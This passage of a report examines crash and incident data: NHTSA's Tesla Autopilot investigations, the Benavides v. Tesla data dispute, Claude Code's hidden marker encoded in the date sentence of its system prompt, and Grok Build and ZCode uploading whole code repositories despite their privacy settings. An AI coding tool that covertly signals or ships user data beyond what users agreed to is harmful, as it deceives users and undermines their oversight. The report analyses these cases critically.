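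NHTSA has itself relied too heavily on such data. In 2017 it announced that the crash rate of certain Teslas had dropped by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The figure was based on mileage and air-bag data that Tesla supplied, and a later critique is titled *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA's much deeper investigation, EA22002, ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, NHTSA studied camera video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and other readings around an impact. The other 510 came from reports under the Standing General Order. For these, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

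| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There was too little information to decide | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 |
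| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

NHTSA based its findings on the first three groups, which totaled 467 crashes. The frontal collisions were the deadliest, killing 14 people. For 109 of these collisions, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and at least ten in 19 of those. NHTSA could check the driver's response in a slightly larger set of crashes, and in 82 percent of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

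NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, concludes that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. Tesla had recalled all of the roughly two million affected cars in December 2023, mainly to improve the warnings to drivers. In its recall filing, Tesla agreed that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse in certain circumstances. Telemetry and stored data covered only some of the crashes, but without them investigators could hardly have measured reactions in fractions of a second.

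NHTSA also tried to estimate how many crashes Tesla's remote data missed. National statistics for 2021 showed that air bags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Since Tesla mostly receives data when an explosive charge fires, such as the one that inflates an air bag, NHTSA concluded that the company learns remotely of only a minority of these crashes. It also found crashes with Autopilot on that telemetry had not reported to Tesla, and said the company was unaware of some severe ones.

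The 18 percent figure is for all American vehicles, so it doesn't directly measure Tesla's coverage. Tesla's true coverage could be higher, because a seat-belt charge can also trigger a report, or lower, because some cars crash out of cellular range or lose their antennas. The missing crashes are not a random sample, because the trigger leaves out mild crashes and the most violent ones are probably the most likely to destroy the antenna.

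The Standing General Order can't fill most of this gap, because its duties begin only when the maker learns of a crash. If the telemetry misses a crash, the maker has nothing to report unless customers, police or journalists supply the information. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents will have the same limit. An AI developer would also find it harder to choose what should trigger a report. An air bag deployment is a clear physical sign that something has gone badly wrong, but a program's dangerous medical advice usually looks like any other text it produces.

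When NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a follow-up investigation, RQ24009, to check whether the recall had worked. It does not seem to have published a conclusion. It has also opened or expanded investigations into Full Self-Driving. Kushner describes one from October 2025 into traffic violations, covering nearly 2.9 million vehicles. By December, the number of incidents in that investigation had risen from 58 to 80. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded another investigation, into how the system performs in glare and fog, to the stage that typically comes before a recall.

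A smaller investigation, into a feature that lets owners summon a parked car, ended in April 2026. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that NHTSA counted 97 crashes, almost all with minor damage and none with a reported injury or air-bag deployment. Such crashes would normally fall below both Tesla's trigger and the order's threshold for Level 2 systems, so other sources of information still matter.

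A car's driving system may also come from a company other than the carmaker. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to cars from other makers. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five cars hit stopped vehicles. In such a crash, the carmaker's telemetry might show the speed and braking but not whose software was in control. An AI developer would have a similar problem if a customer built the developer's model into another company's product.

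### Benavides v. Tesla: a record that only Tesla seemed to have

The crash that Kushner reconstructs happened near Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

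Within about three minutes, the car packed its video and other data into a single file and sent it to Tesla. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a strongly worded Electrek article, takes this sequence from the trial transcripts. Unlinking removes a file from the computer's index and frees its space, but the contents remain until other data overwrites them. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, says this was standard practice at the time.

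The police officer investigating Benavides's death asked Tesla for help, and a company lawyer told him what to write in his request. Tesla then supplied records from the car's entertainment system and, by Kushner's account, one forward-facing video. In June 2019 the officer took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician who had never done this kind of work connected it to another car and said the data were corrupted. The technician later signed a declaration that he hadn't powered up the computer that day, but forensic evidence showed that somebody had. At the trial he said he hadn't read the declaration carefully enough.

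Benavides's family and Angulo sued. In November 2024 Tesla's outside lawyer wrote that the data the company had received from the car "does not include either the crash video or snapshot data". A judge ordered Tesla to cooperate in examining the computer, and late that year the plaintiffs' experts copied the contents of its memory chip. They worked with a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking apart Tesla computers. The Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData (2025), reported that within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

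The chip also held the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Electrek reports that the plaintiffs used these details to demand Tesla's server records. In May 2025, shortly before a hearing on possible penalties, Tesla produced the original file and logs showing that it had been on the server since minutes after the crash. This is hard to reconcile with testimony from Tesla's Autopilot manager, who thought somebody at the company had most likely deleted the snapshot along with many other files. He may have testified before Tesla found the file, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

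The recovered data helped both sides. They showed that Autopilot was on, that its map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, and that the software had detected the stop sign and the parked vehicle. They also confirmed that McGee's hands were off the wheel. Electrek says there was no record of an alert to take over, but Kushner describes one in the last seconds, too late to help.

Tesla said after the trial that it had not deliberately suppressed the data but had been unable to find them. It blames McGee alone for the crash, because he was speeding, looking away from the road and pressing the accelerator, and it argues that no car available in 2019 could have prevented it. In its August 2025 motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) also argued that the judge should not have let the jury hear the evidence about the data, and that this evidence had prejudiced the jury.

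The jury had decided on 1 August that McGee was 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. It held Tesla liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned the car's design and warnings, and the jury did not find that Tesla had concealed evidence. According to Tesla's motion, the judge had ruled that how Tesla handled data after the crash was too remote from the injuries to justify punitive damages. Still, the evidence can't have helped Tesla's credibility with the jury.

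In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. One of them, the Washington Legal Foundation, argued that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that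 also supports Tesla.

One case can't show how Tesla usually handles crash data. In another lawsuit, over a crash near Houston, the plaintiffs also alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data. They later told Business Insider, which published Kushner's article, that they had found Tesla had not deleted the data.

### Who else should hold the record?

Whether Tesla concealed the snapshot or simply couldn't find it, the maker should not be the only holder of the record after a serious accident. Any maker has a motive to conceal records that may show its product was at fault, and if Tesla couldn't find the file, it was still a poor custodian of what it believed to be the only copy. The plaintiffs in Benavides obtained the record only because the deleted file had survived on a chip for more than five years and they found someone with the unusual skill to read it.

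The Standing General Order gives NHTSA a second source of information, but much of it is the company's own description of the crash. The public sees even less, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Washington, a writer for Torque News, found that Tesla had filed 18 reports on crashes of its automated driving system with every account blacked out, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had filed 697 with full explanations. Waymo's practice makes it hard to argue that every such account has to be secret.

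Electrek has tried to fill in some of the details redacted from Tesla's reports by matching the time, city and vehicle to crashes in the local news. In several fatal cases, the news reports hadn't mentioned driver assistance, although Tesla had told NHTSA that it was on. Electrek is also asking police forces whether they received Tesla's raw data or only the company's interpretation. Without the data, police can't check the interpretation, even if it is honest.

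The simplest improvement would be to keep the copy on the device after the upload, protected from overwriting, until investigators have had a chance to read it. They would also need a tool that reads the file without the maker's help. A local copy may expose private information, and an owner who caused the accident might want to destroy it. But the owner and the maker will often want to blame each other, so the record is safer if each has a copy.

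An AI developer could do the same with a model on a customer's server. After a serious incident, the program would save its log on the server and send a copy to the developer only under the terms the customer had accepted. People outside both organisations, like Benavides's family, would still need a court or a regulator to get access, but they could seek the log from either the customer or the developer.

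Sharing the file's checksum would be a simpler safeguard. The checksum was on the Autopilot computer from the day of the crash, but the plaintiffs learned it only after copying the chip. If the car had also sent the checksum and the time of the upload to its owner or to NHTSA, Tesla could hardly have disputed in 2024 that the snapshot existed. Owners would have little reason to object, because a checksum reveals almost nothing about the journey or the driver.

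## Claude Code: a hidden signal meant to detect abuse

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Unlike a Tesla, which runs its driving software on board, it is a client that can read files and run commands on the programmer's computer but calls a Claude model on servers elsewhere. Anthropic can look for abuse in the requests that reach it directly, but some customers send theirs through an intermediate address, which can make it harder for Anthropic to tell who is using the model. For several months in 2026, Claude Code secretly marked some of the requests sent this way.

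### What the client sends in normal use

Each request contains the user's prompt, any files and command results that the client adds, and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation. According to a version of Anthropic's *Data usage* from before June 2026, the company normally keeps this material for 30 days, or for five years for individuals who let it train models on their data.

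The client also sends telemetry about its speed, reliability and usage, which Anthropic says excludes code and file paths. It sends error reports to Sentry, an outside company. Both kinds of reporting are on by default for customers who connect directly to Anthropic, and normally off for those who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic's current list of settings includes four that reduce this traffic:

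| Setting | What it stops | What else it turns off |
|---|---|---|
| DISABLE_TELEMETRY | Usage telemetry | Satisfaction surveys and feature flags |
| DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING | Error reports | Nothing listed |
| DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND | Feedback reports, including those that Claude drafts | Nothing listed |
| CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC | All of the above | Automatic updates and feature flags, among other things |

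Feature flags are switches on a developer's server that turn features on or off in software it has already shipped. With the broadest setting, the user has to install security updates by hand. None of the four settings stops the requests to the model.

One safety check in Claude Code has its own off switch. Before Claude reads a web page, the client sends the site's name to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist. According to Anthropic's description from before June, the client did not send the full address or the page's contents. The check ran whichever cloud the customer used, and even the broadest opt-out setting left it on. This is a good way to run a safety signal because the check has one stated purpose, sends very little data, and lets users turn it off without losing anything else.

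Organisations can also have Claude Code send usage records to their own server. These records leave out prompt text unless the organisation asks for it. Anthropic prevents a project's settings files from turning this export on or choosing its destination, which protects a programmer who downloads a stranger's project. An employer that uses the feature has its own record of what the agent did, unlike Benavides's family, who had no such record of their own when they sued Tesla.

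### The marker in the date

On 30 June 2026 a web developer known as Thereallo, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, described a function that none of this documentation mentioned. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Thereallo had been inspecting version 2.1.196 of the client, which Anthropic had signed the day before. The system prompt gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The function could replace the apostrophe with a similar-looking character and the hyphens with slashes.

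The function first checked the address the client was sending requests to. If the user had left the address unchanged or set it to Anthropic's own, the function wrote the normal sentence and did nothing more. Otherwise, it compared the address with a list of domains belonging to Chinese companies, AI developers, and services that resell or relay access to models. It also searched the address for eleven keywords associated with Chinese AI laboratories, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", and checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi.

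The apostrophe carried the results of the two address checks:

| What the address matched | Character in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| Neither list | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| The domain list | Right single quotation mark |
| The keyword list | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Both lists | Modifier letter prime |

The date carried the third result, with slashes for a Chinese time zone and hyphens for any other. The marker therefore held only three yes-or-no answers, far less data than the whole-project uploads that researchers found in other coding tools the same year. Anthropic had also scrambled both lists inside the program, so searching the file for a company's name would not have found them.

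The function only roughly tracked Chinese users, though news reports often described it as doing so. It left the date unmarked for a programmer in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic, but marked it for one in Berlin who used a listed reseller. The function also matched any address ending in a listed domain, and the list included "cn". It thus counted every address under China's national domain as known, including any that a university or an ordinary business had set up for its own staff.

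Most users were probably unaffected, since the function stopped early for anyone who had not changed the address. Thereallo's own computer would have produced the normal sentence. People who used internal company gateways, local proxies, research set-ups, or programs that distribute requests among several models were at risk of being marked. Thereallo complained that the feature mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". The published code only partly supports this, because a company gateway in Germany whose address matched neither list also sent the normal sentence, though an unusual set-up in China was enough to produce a mark.

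The marker does badly on consent, because nobody had agreed to it, and worse on opacity. Sony BMG's music player sent its album code in a separate message that a traffic capture could pick out. Claude Code's marker was hidden in a correct sentence about the date, so someone reading a traffic capture would have to examine the codes of individual characters to notice it. The code that Thereallo published doesn't check the telemetry setting, so users who had turned telemetry off would apparently have sent the marker anyway. They also couldn't block it at the router, because it travelled inside a request they needed.

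Thereallo showed what the client wrote into the request but could only infer what happened next. Anthropic's servers probably read the marker, since there is no other obvious reason to produce it, but no outsider has seen them do so.

### What Anthropic explained

Anthropic did not dispute the finding. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at the company, confirmed on X that the code was an "experiment" dating from March. It was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from another developer's model.

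Resale and distillation were both real problems. Belanger cites a Washington Post report that resellers were offering $100-a-month subscriptions for as little as $12. In February, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had found substantial evidence that most of the Chinese models they examined had been distilled, mainly from American models. One of Alibaba's models sometimes identified itself as Claude. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies do it too, but sending Claude millions of prompts to copy it breaks Anthropic's terms. A request that arrives through a known reseller, or through an address containing a rival laboratory's name, is useful evidence of either practice.

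Shihipar also said that Anthropic had "been meaning to take this down for a while" because its engineers had since introduced stronger protections. This was presumably meant to reassure people, but it also means that the client kept marking requests after the company had better ways to catch the abuse. A hidden experiment can easily outlast its purpose because users who don't know about it can't ask when it will end.

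The company removed the code within days. The website Noqta dates the removal to 2 July, in version 2.1.197, and says the official list of changes did not mention it. Other accounts confirm the removal but not those details. If Noqta is right, users could not have learned from the release notes that the marker had been added or removed.

Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that the company had not published a detailed account of the feature. Shihipar explained the aim but left out most of what an affected customer would want to know, including how many requests carried a mark, whether Anthropic restricted or closed accounts because of one, how long it kept the results, and why it hid the signal. An experiment should also have a result, such as how often a marked request really came from a reseller, but Anthropic has not given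 one.

The experiment began in March, so it can't have been a response to the US government's decision on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, although Malwarebytes suggested that it may have been.

### Would a documented field have worked?

Thereallo wrote that the feature was not malicious and that its purpose made sense, but objected to the method. If Anthropic wanted to detect requests sent through other addresses, it could have said so, described the policy in its release notes, and put the result in a documented telemetry field. Thereallo argued that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". That matters more for a coding agent than for most software, because users let the agent read their files and run commands.

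The best argument for secrecy is that people who know how a company detects fraud can avoid being caught, though Anthropic does not seem to have made this argument in public. For this reason, companies that look for fraud rarely publish their criteria. Disclosing the two lists in full would have helped resellers avoid detection.

But this justifies hiding the lists, not hiding the check itself. Anthropic could have told users that the client reports whether a custom address appears to belong to a reseller or a competing laboratory, while keeping the entries secret. Microsoft gave the Canadian privacy office a roughly similar assurance when it promised to keep its engineers' requests for extra data within published categories. Disclosure would have led a few resellers to take more care, so Anthropic would have lost some detections. It would also have let owners of legitimate gateways ask whether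 the check had misclassified their gateways.

Thereallo pointed out that the marker was weak against determined abusers. Secrecy therefore helped Anthropic less than it would help a bank, and users with nothing to hide were the most likely to send an accurate marker.

Anthropic's current documentation describes several similar features openly. Anthropic states in its list of settings that since version 2.1.196, the release Thereallo examined, the client has disabled Remote Control, a way to follow a local session from elsewhere, whenever requests go to an address other than Anthropic's. The same list describes an "attribution block" at the start of the system prompt, which contains the client's version and a fingerprint of the prompt, and gives the setting that removes it in most cases. On 3 November, Anthropic added a field called "anthropic.custom_base_url" to the records that organisations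 can export to their own servers (Anthropic, 2026). These examples show that documenting such a field is practical, though not that a documented field would have caught many resellers.

The secrecy also had a commercial cost. On 3 July, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code for work. Belanger quotes an internal memo that blamed "back-door risks". The term was wrong, because a back door normally means a hidden way into a computer and Thereallo found only a signal going out. Alibaba had other reasons to leave. Anthropic had accused it of distillation the month before, and a source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. Still, the discovery gave Alibaba a respectable reason for the ban, and a security department with no quarrel with Anthropic could have made the same decision.

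Malwarebytes advised worried developers to record which version of an AI client they use, review updates before installing them, and capture the client's requests in a test environment to look for unusual characters. These steps are sensible for a company with a security team but a lot to ask of an individual.

### Reports that Claude drafts about its own failures

Since August 2026, Claude Code has also had a reporting feature that is on by default. Claude drafts a report when a tool or command keeps failing, when Claude can't help with a request, when the user points out a mistake or Claude detects one, or when the user asks it to file feedback. The client saves the draft in a folder on the user's computer, and Anthropic states that "nothing reaches Anthropic until you send it".

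The user sees a card with the draft's title and can review the draft, send it as written or dismiss it. Sending from the card takes two presses of the same key, which makes an accidental report less likely. By default, a session shows at most three cards, though Anthropic can change that limit from its server. After dismissing a card, the user sees a prompt to turn the feature off, which no longer appears once they have declined twice.

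A report contains the title, product area and details that Claude wrote, along with the client's version, the operating system and the model. It also lists the IDs of recent requests. Anthropic's engineers can presumably use these to find the matching records on the company's servers, if it still has them, so even a short report may let them see more of the conversation than the user can see in the report. The client doesn't send the name of the user's working folder.

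The handling of transcripts is less careful. Sending a draft straight from the card never includes the conversation, but on the review screen the option to send the transcript defaults to "yes" if the transcript is still available. A user who opens the draft to check it before sending may therefore upload a whole session, perhaps including source code, by overlooking a single line. Anthropic keeps these reports for as long as ordinary feedback, which was five years according to the *Data usage* page from before June. A default of "no" would fit better with the rest of the design.

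The client deletes unsent drafts after 30 days at most and keeps no more than ten at a time. Users can turn the feature off or silence the cards, but an administrator's choice overrides theirs. The feature is available only in interactive terminal sessions on the user's own machine that connect to Claude through Anthropic rather than another company's cloud. It is also unavailable to organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data. Anthropic will not learn of failures at these organisations in this way, though their work may well be the most sensitive.

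Like the old Windows crash dialog, the feature prompts the user after something has gone wrong. A program can easily detect a crash, but Claude has to recognise that its own work was bad. If it deletes the wrong folder and neither it nor the user notices, there will be no draft report. An error that Claude mistakes for success is probably more dangerous than a command that fails repeatedly, and is also less likely to be reported.

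The feature also won't reveal much deliberate misuse, because the person responsible can discard the draft. The marker targeted people who would never have agreed to report themselves, so asking permission would not have worked, although Anthropic could still have told users about the marker.

### An instruction file that needed telemetry

Programmers often leave written instructions for coding agents in a project folder. Claude Code uses a file called CLAUDE.md for this, while several other tools use AGENTS.md. Version 2.1.277 of Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. In September 2026 it emerged that this did not work for some people who had turned telemetry off. Anthropic confirms that before version 2.1.281, some sessions read only CLAUDE.md, "such as those on Amazon Bedrock or with telemetry disabled".

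The file is on the user's own disk, so the client can read it without sending usage data. Anthropic's page doesn't give the cause, but it is likely feature flags. DISABLE_TELEMETRY also stops the client from fetching these flags, and without them the client uses the defaults in its code. If the default for the new feature was "off", users with telemetry disabled would not get it. The gap on Amazon Bedrock fits this explanation, because telemetry is normally off there too.

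So this was probably a side effect and not a penalty for refusing telemetry. It could still do harm, because an instruction file may list commands an agent must never run or a database it must leave alone, and an agent that hasn't read the file may break those rules. The fault was also hard to notice. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.280 the commands that list the files Claude has loaded omitted an AGENTS.md file even when Claude had read it. A user who checked would have seen the same list whether or not the feature was working, and could only ask Claude what its instructions were.

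Anthropic has since made more features independent of the flags. On 30 October it extended the automatic summarising of long, idle conversations to subscribers with telemetry off, and on 6 November it did the same for a way of running long tasks in the background. Remote Control still needs the flags. According to Anthropic's changelog, the 6 November release also added a setting that stops the client from fetching flags but leaves telemetry on. That helps users who don't want the company to change the program's behaviour remotely. Users who object to telemetry need a way to stop the reports and keep the flags, but DISABLE_TELEMETRY still turns off both.

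The same release also changed a safeguard in auto mode, where Claude Code doesn't ask the user to approve most actions. Instead, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews them and can block them. Claude Code can have Anthropic's server do this review or send its own requests to a classifier. Since 6 November, if telemetry or feature flags are off and the server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses the action. It no longer falls back on its built-in classifier unless the user changes a setting.

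This is the right way for a safeguard to fail, because the action still has to be reviewed before it goes ahead. But users who turned telemetry off now get more interruptions, and some may turn it back on to avoid them. Others may get used to approving every request without reading it, which would leave them less safe than they were with the classifier.

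## Grok Build and ZCode: uploads that the privacy settings did not stop

Claude Code's marker added three yes-or-no answers to a request that the user was sending anyway. Two other coding agents sent far more in 2026. Grok Build, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ZCode, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, copied whole programming projects to cloud storage, including old versions and files that the agent had never opened. Both programs had privacy settings that users could easily assume controlled these uploads, but turning them off did not stop the uploads.

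### Testing Grok Build with marked files

In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, a researcher known as cereblab (2026) describes tests of version 0.2.93 on a Mac in July. Because Grok Build encrypts its traffic, cereblab used an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the client and the internet, decrypts each message, records it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. This worked because cereblab had set the computer to trust the proxy's security certificate, and Grok Build didn't require a particular certificate.

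Each file in the test projects contained a unique string of characters, so cereblab could tell which file a string in the traffic had come from. One was a ".env" file, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. The ones in this file were fake.

Grok Build sent data to xAI through two channels. One carried the conversation with the model, and when Grok read the .env file, this channel sent the fake passwords unaltered. That was partly to be expected, although a more carefully designed client might have removed them. The other channel sent data to cloud storage.

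For the main test, cereblab planted a marked file in a real project and told Grok to reply "OK" without reading or opening any files. Grok Build uploaded the whole project anyway, as a Git bundle. Git is the system most programmers use to track versions of their work, and a bundle is a single file from which anyone can rebuild a project and its history. cereblab rebuilt the project from the intercepted upload and found the marked file intact. The same test on an unrelated project gave the same result.

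In a separate run, cereblab measured how much Grok Build would send from a project containing about 12 GB of random data, which the client could not compress. By the time cereblab stopped recording, 5.10 GiB had gone to storage and only 192 KB to the model, a ratio of about 27,800 to 1. The model can't have needed the files that went only to storage. The uploads continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the server was refusing further requests to the model.

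xAI offered a setting called "Improve the model". It was off when cereblab recovered the unread file, and the server was still telling the client that uploading was enabled.

cereblab is careful about what these tests did not prove. They don't show that xAI trained a model on the uploaded code. cereblab also did not test whether Grok Build uploads files that the programmer has told Git to ignore, did not search all of xAI's documentation for a description of the uploads, and did not try every combination of settings. An early draft had even concluded that the large uploads failed. It relied on a tool that measured the traffic of a single process, which can miss uploads that a second process carries out. Anyone who repeats such a test needs to record everything that leaves the machine.

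A commenter under the report found that a line in Grok Build's configuration file, "disable_codebase_upload", did block the project uploads, even when the commenter tried to force them on. The commenter's log also listed 339 project copies queued for upload, including some from a session that covered a user's entire home folder.

### What xAI did, and what it said about users' choices

On 13 July the uploads stopped, although cereblab was still running the same version. The Hacker News reports that six retests found no uploads to storage and that xAI's server was now sending the client an instruction not to make them. Another developer's account received the same instruction. The server-side change was the fastest way to protect users, since nobody had to install anything. But a later build still contained the upload code, so xAI could resume the uploads without an update.

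Musk promised that all data already uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". No independent audit had confirmed the deletion, according to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*. On 15 July xAI also published Grok Build's source code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) describes remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error. xAI left out the development history, so outsiders can't tell from the released code when the company added the uploads or who asked for them.

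In the announcement that Willison quotes, xAI wrote, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Musk similarly said that "your privacy settings are always respected". Whether the capture contradicts them depends on which setting they meant. If they meant the line in the configuration file, the commenter's tests support them. If they meant "Improve the model", xAI could reply that this setting only governed training, and nobody has shown that xAI trained on the code of people who had turned it off. But few users would have known about the configuration file, and "Improve the model" was the obvious place to look.

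xAI's marketing is harder to defend. TNW quotes a claim that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". The capture shows that this was false.

xAI also directed individual users to a command, "/privacy", that turns off retention and deletes data the company already holds. (Companies with a zero-retention contract had their own arrangement.) cereblab tested the command with the proxy and found that it did not limit what the client sent.

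The only reason anyone at the company gave was Musk's remark that keeping some data helps with debugging. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the engineering newsletter writer Gergely replies that version history and password files are in no way useful for that. This is a little overstated, since copies of a project from before and after a bad edit could help an engineer reproduce the fault. But an engineer would rarely need the full history, and nobody needs a copy from every user. Microsoft's crash reporting normally needed only a few examples of each crash. The Hacker News notes that xAI has not explained why it uploaded whole projects by default, how long it kept them, or how many people it affected.

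cereblab also compared Grok Build with three rivals. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no copy of the project. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so that result is weaker. A test designed to find bulk uploads could also easily miss a small signal like Claude Code's marker, so it can't establish that a tool sends nothing unexpected.

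### ZCode's locked archives

Two months later a developer was clearing space on a laptop and found a 313 MB encrypted file that ZCode had created. ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, reconstructed its purpose from the program's code and the records beside it. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. ZCode asks Zhipu's server for permission to upload and for a public encryption key.
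2. It compresses the project and encrypts the result on the user's computer.
3. It uses the public key to lock the key that would open the archive.
4. It uploads the archive to Alibaba's cloud storage, which notifies Zhipu.

A file encrypted with a public key can be opened only with the matching private key, which Zhipu never sent to users. ferstar therefore had a file made from ferstar's own work but could not open it. ferstar argued that if the archives were meant for restoring earlier versions, the user should have held the key, as with an ordinary backup.

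An unencrypted list of contents gave some idea of what such an archive held. In one list of 42,411 files, Git's folder made up 86.6 percent of the archive, and current code and documents about 13.4 percent. Most of the Git material was stored copies of large files. The rest included old versions of the project, which may contain passwords that a programmer deleted years ago. ZCode had a filter for password files, but 林 and 郑 explain in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪* that the program approved everything in Git's folder before the filter could check it.

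ZCode uploaded projects whatever the user chose in the two settings that looked relevant. One, which translates roughly as "optimise experience", controlled only whether Zhipu could train on the data, and the other, "repository snapshot index", only whether Zhipu's server indexed archives it had already received. The code that packed and uploaded projects started with the program whenever the user was logged in. It ran before each question to the model and after each task, up to 62 times in one session. When ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode made a new one within half an hour.

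ferstar's archive had not actually left the laptop, because 564 attempts to upload it had failed. Better evidence came from another developer, Feng Ruohang, who repeated the analysis on a Mac and found that ZCode had recorded at least one archive as accepted by the server. According to the code, it makes that record only after the server confirms receipt. This is less direct than cereblab's intercepted bundle, but it strongly suggests that ZCode's uploads did reach the company.

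### Zhipu's explanation and promises

Zhipu apologised the same day. It blamed a code-indexing feature that supported Repo Wiki, a tool that writes project documentation, and other functions. Zhipu said that generating a wiki page could upload the project and that the feature had been on by default at launch. It also said that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready.

That doesn't explain much of what ferstar found. As 林 and 郑 point out, ZCode prepared an archive before every question, whether or not the user wanted a wiki page. Zhipu now states in its documentation that Repo Wiki doesn't read version history, so the feature evidently doesn't need that history, which filled most of the archive. Indexing also doesn't require a company to store the code. Gergely describes how the coding tool Cursor makes an index on the user's machine and sends its server numerical summaries of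 the code, without storing the code there.

The release notes for a version dated 16 September, two days before ferstar's post, also listed a reduction in the memory that "repository snapshot upload" used, so the engineers probably knew about the uploads. Zhipu removed that entry after the controversy began.

None of this proves that Zhipu wanted the code for training. 林 and 郑 note that a record of what a programmer asked, what the agent changed and whether the programmer undid the change would be valuable training data. But they think a company deliberately collecting training data would have chosen the useful parts rather than hundreds of megabytes of cached files. They suspect that Zhipu made an aggressive product decision and its engineers reused a general packing routine, which seems more likely.

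Zhipu's record on its promises is mixed:

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stop the uploads | Version 3.14.0, released on 19 September, removed them, and ferstar confirmed this |
| Publish the source code | Zhipu did so by 21 September |
| Invite outside reviewers | Two organisations checked the storage and the new client |
| Publish monthly security audits | It is not clear that any have appeared |

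The release notes collected in Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describe the repair only as fixing "abnormal uploads in the repository wiki". 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议*, a news item of 21 September, reports the promise of monthly audits.

According to Zhipu's statement, which 凤凰网科技's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026) reproduces, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data in the storage area, and the security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Zhipu had deleted the area and its contents. NSFOCUS also found no remaining way for the new client to upload a project. Both checks came after Zhipu had made its changes, so they can show that the storage was empty by then, but can't confirm Zhipu's claim that it had destroyed each upload immediately. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) adds that the full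 reports had not been published, and that Zhipu had not disclosed whether anyone had opened or decrypted the archives.

Some business customers publicly demanded that the company answer for the uploads, and its share price fell, according to DoNews' *近400人维权、股价下跌，智谱ZCode陷入信任危机的72小时* (2026).

### Transmission, retention and training

The settings in both programs may well have worked as intended. They controlled what each company did with the data after receiving it, but users wanted to know whether the data would leave their machines at all.

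| What the user controls | Grok Build | ZCode before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission: whether data leaves the machine | A line in a configuration file | No working switch in the program |
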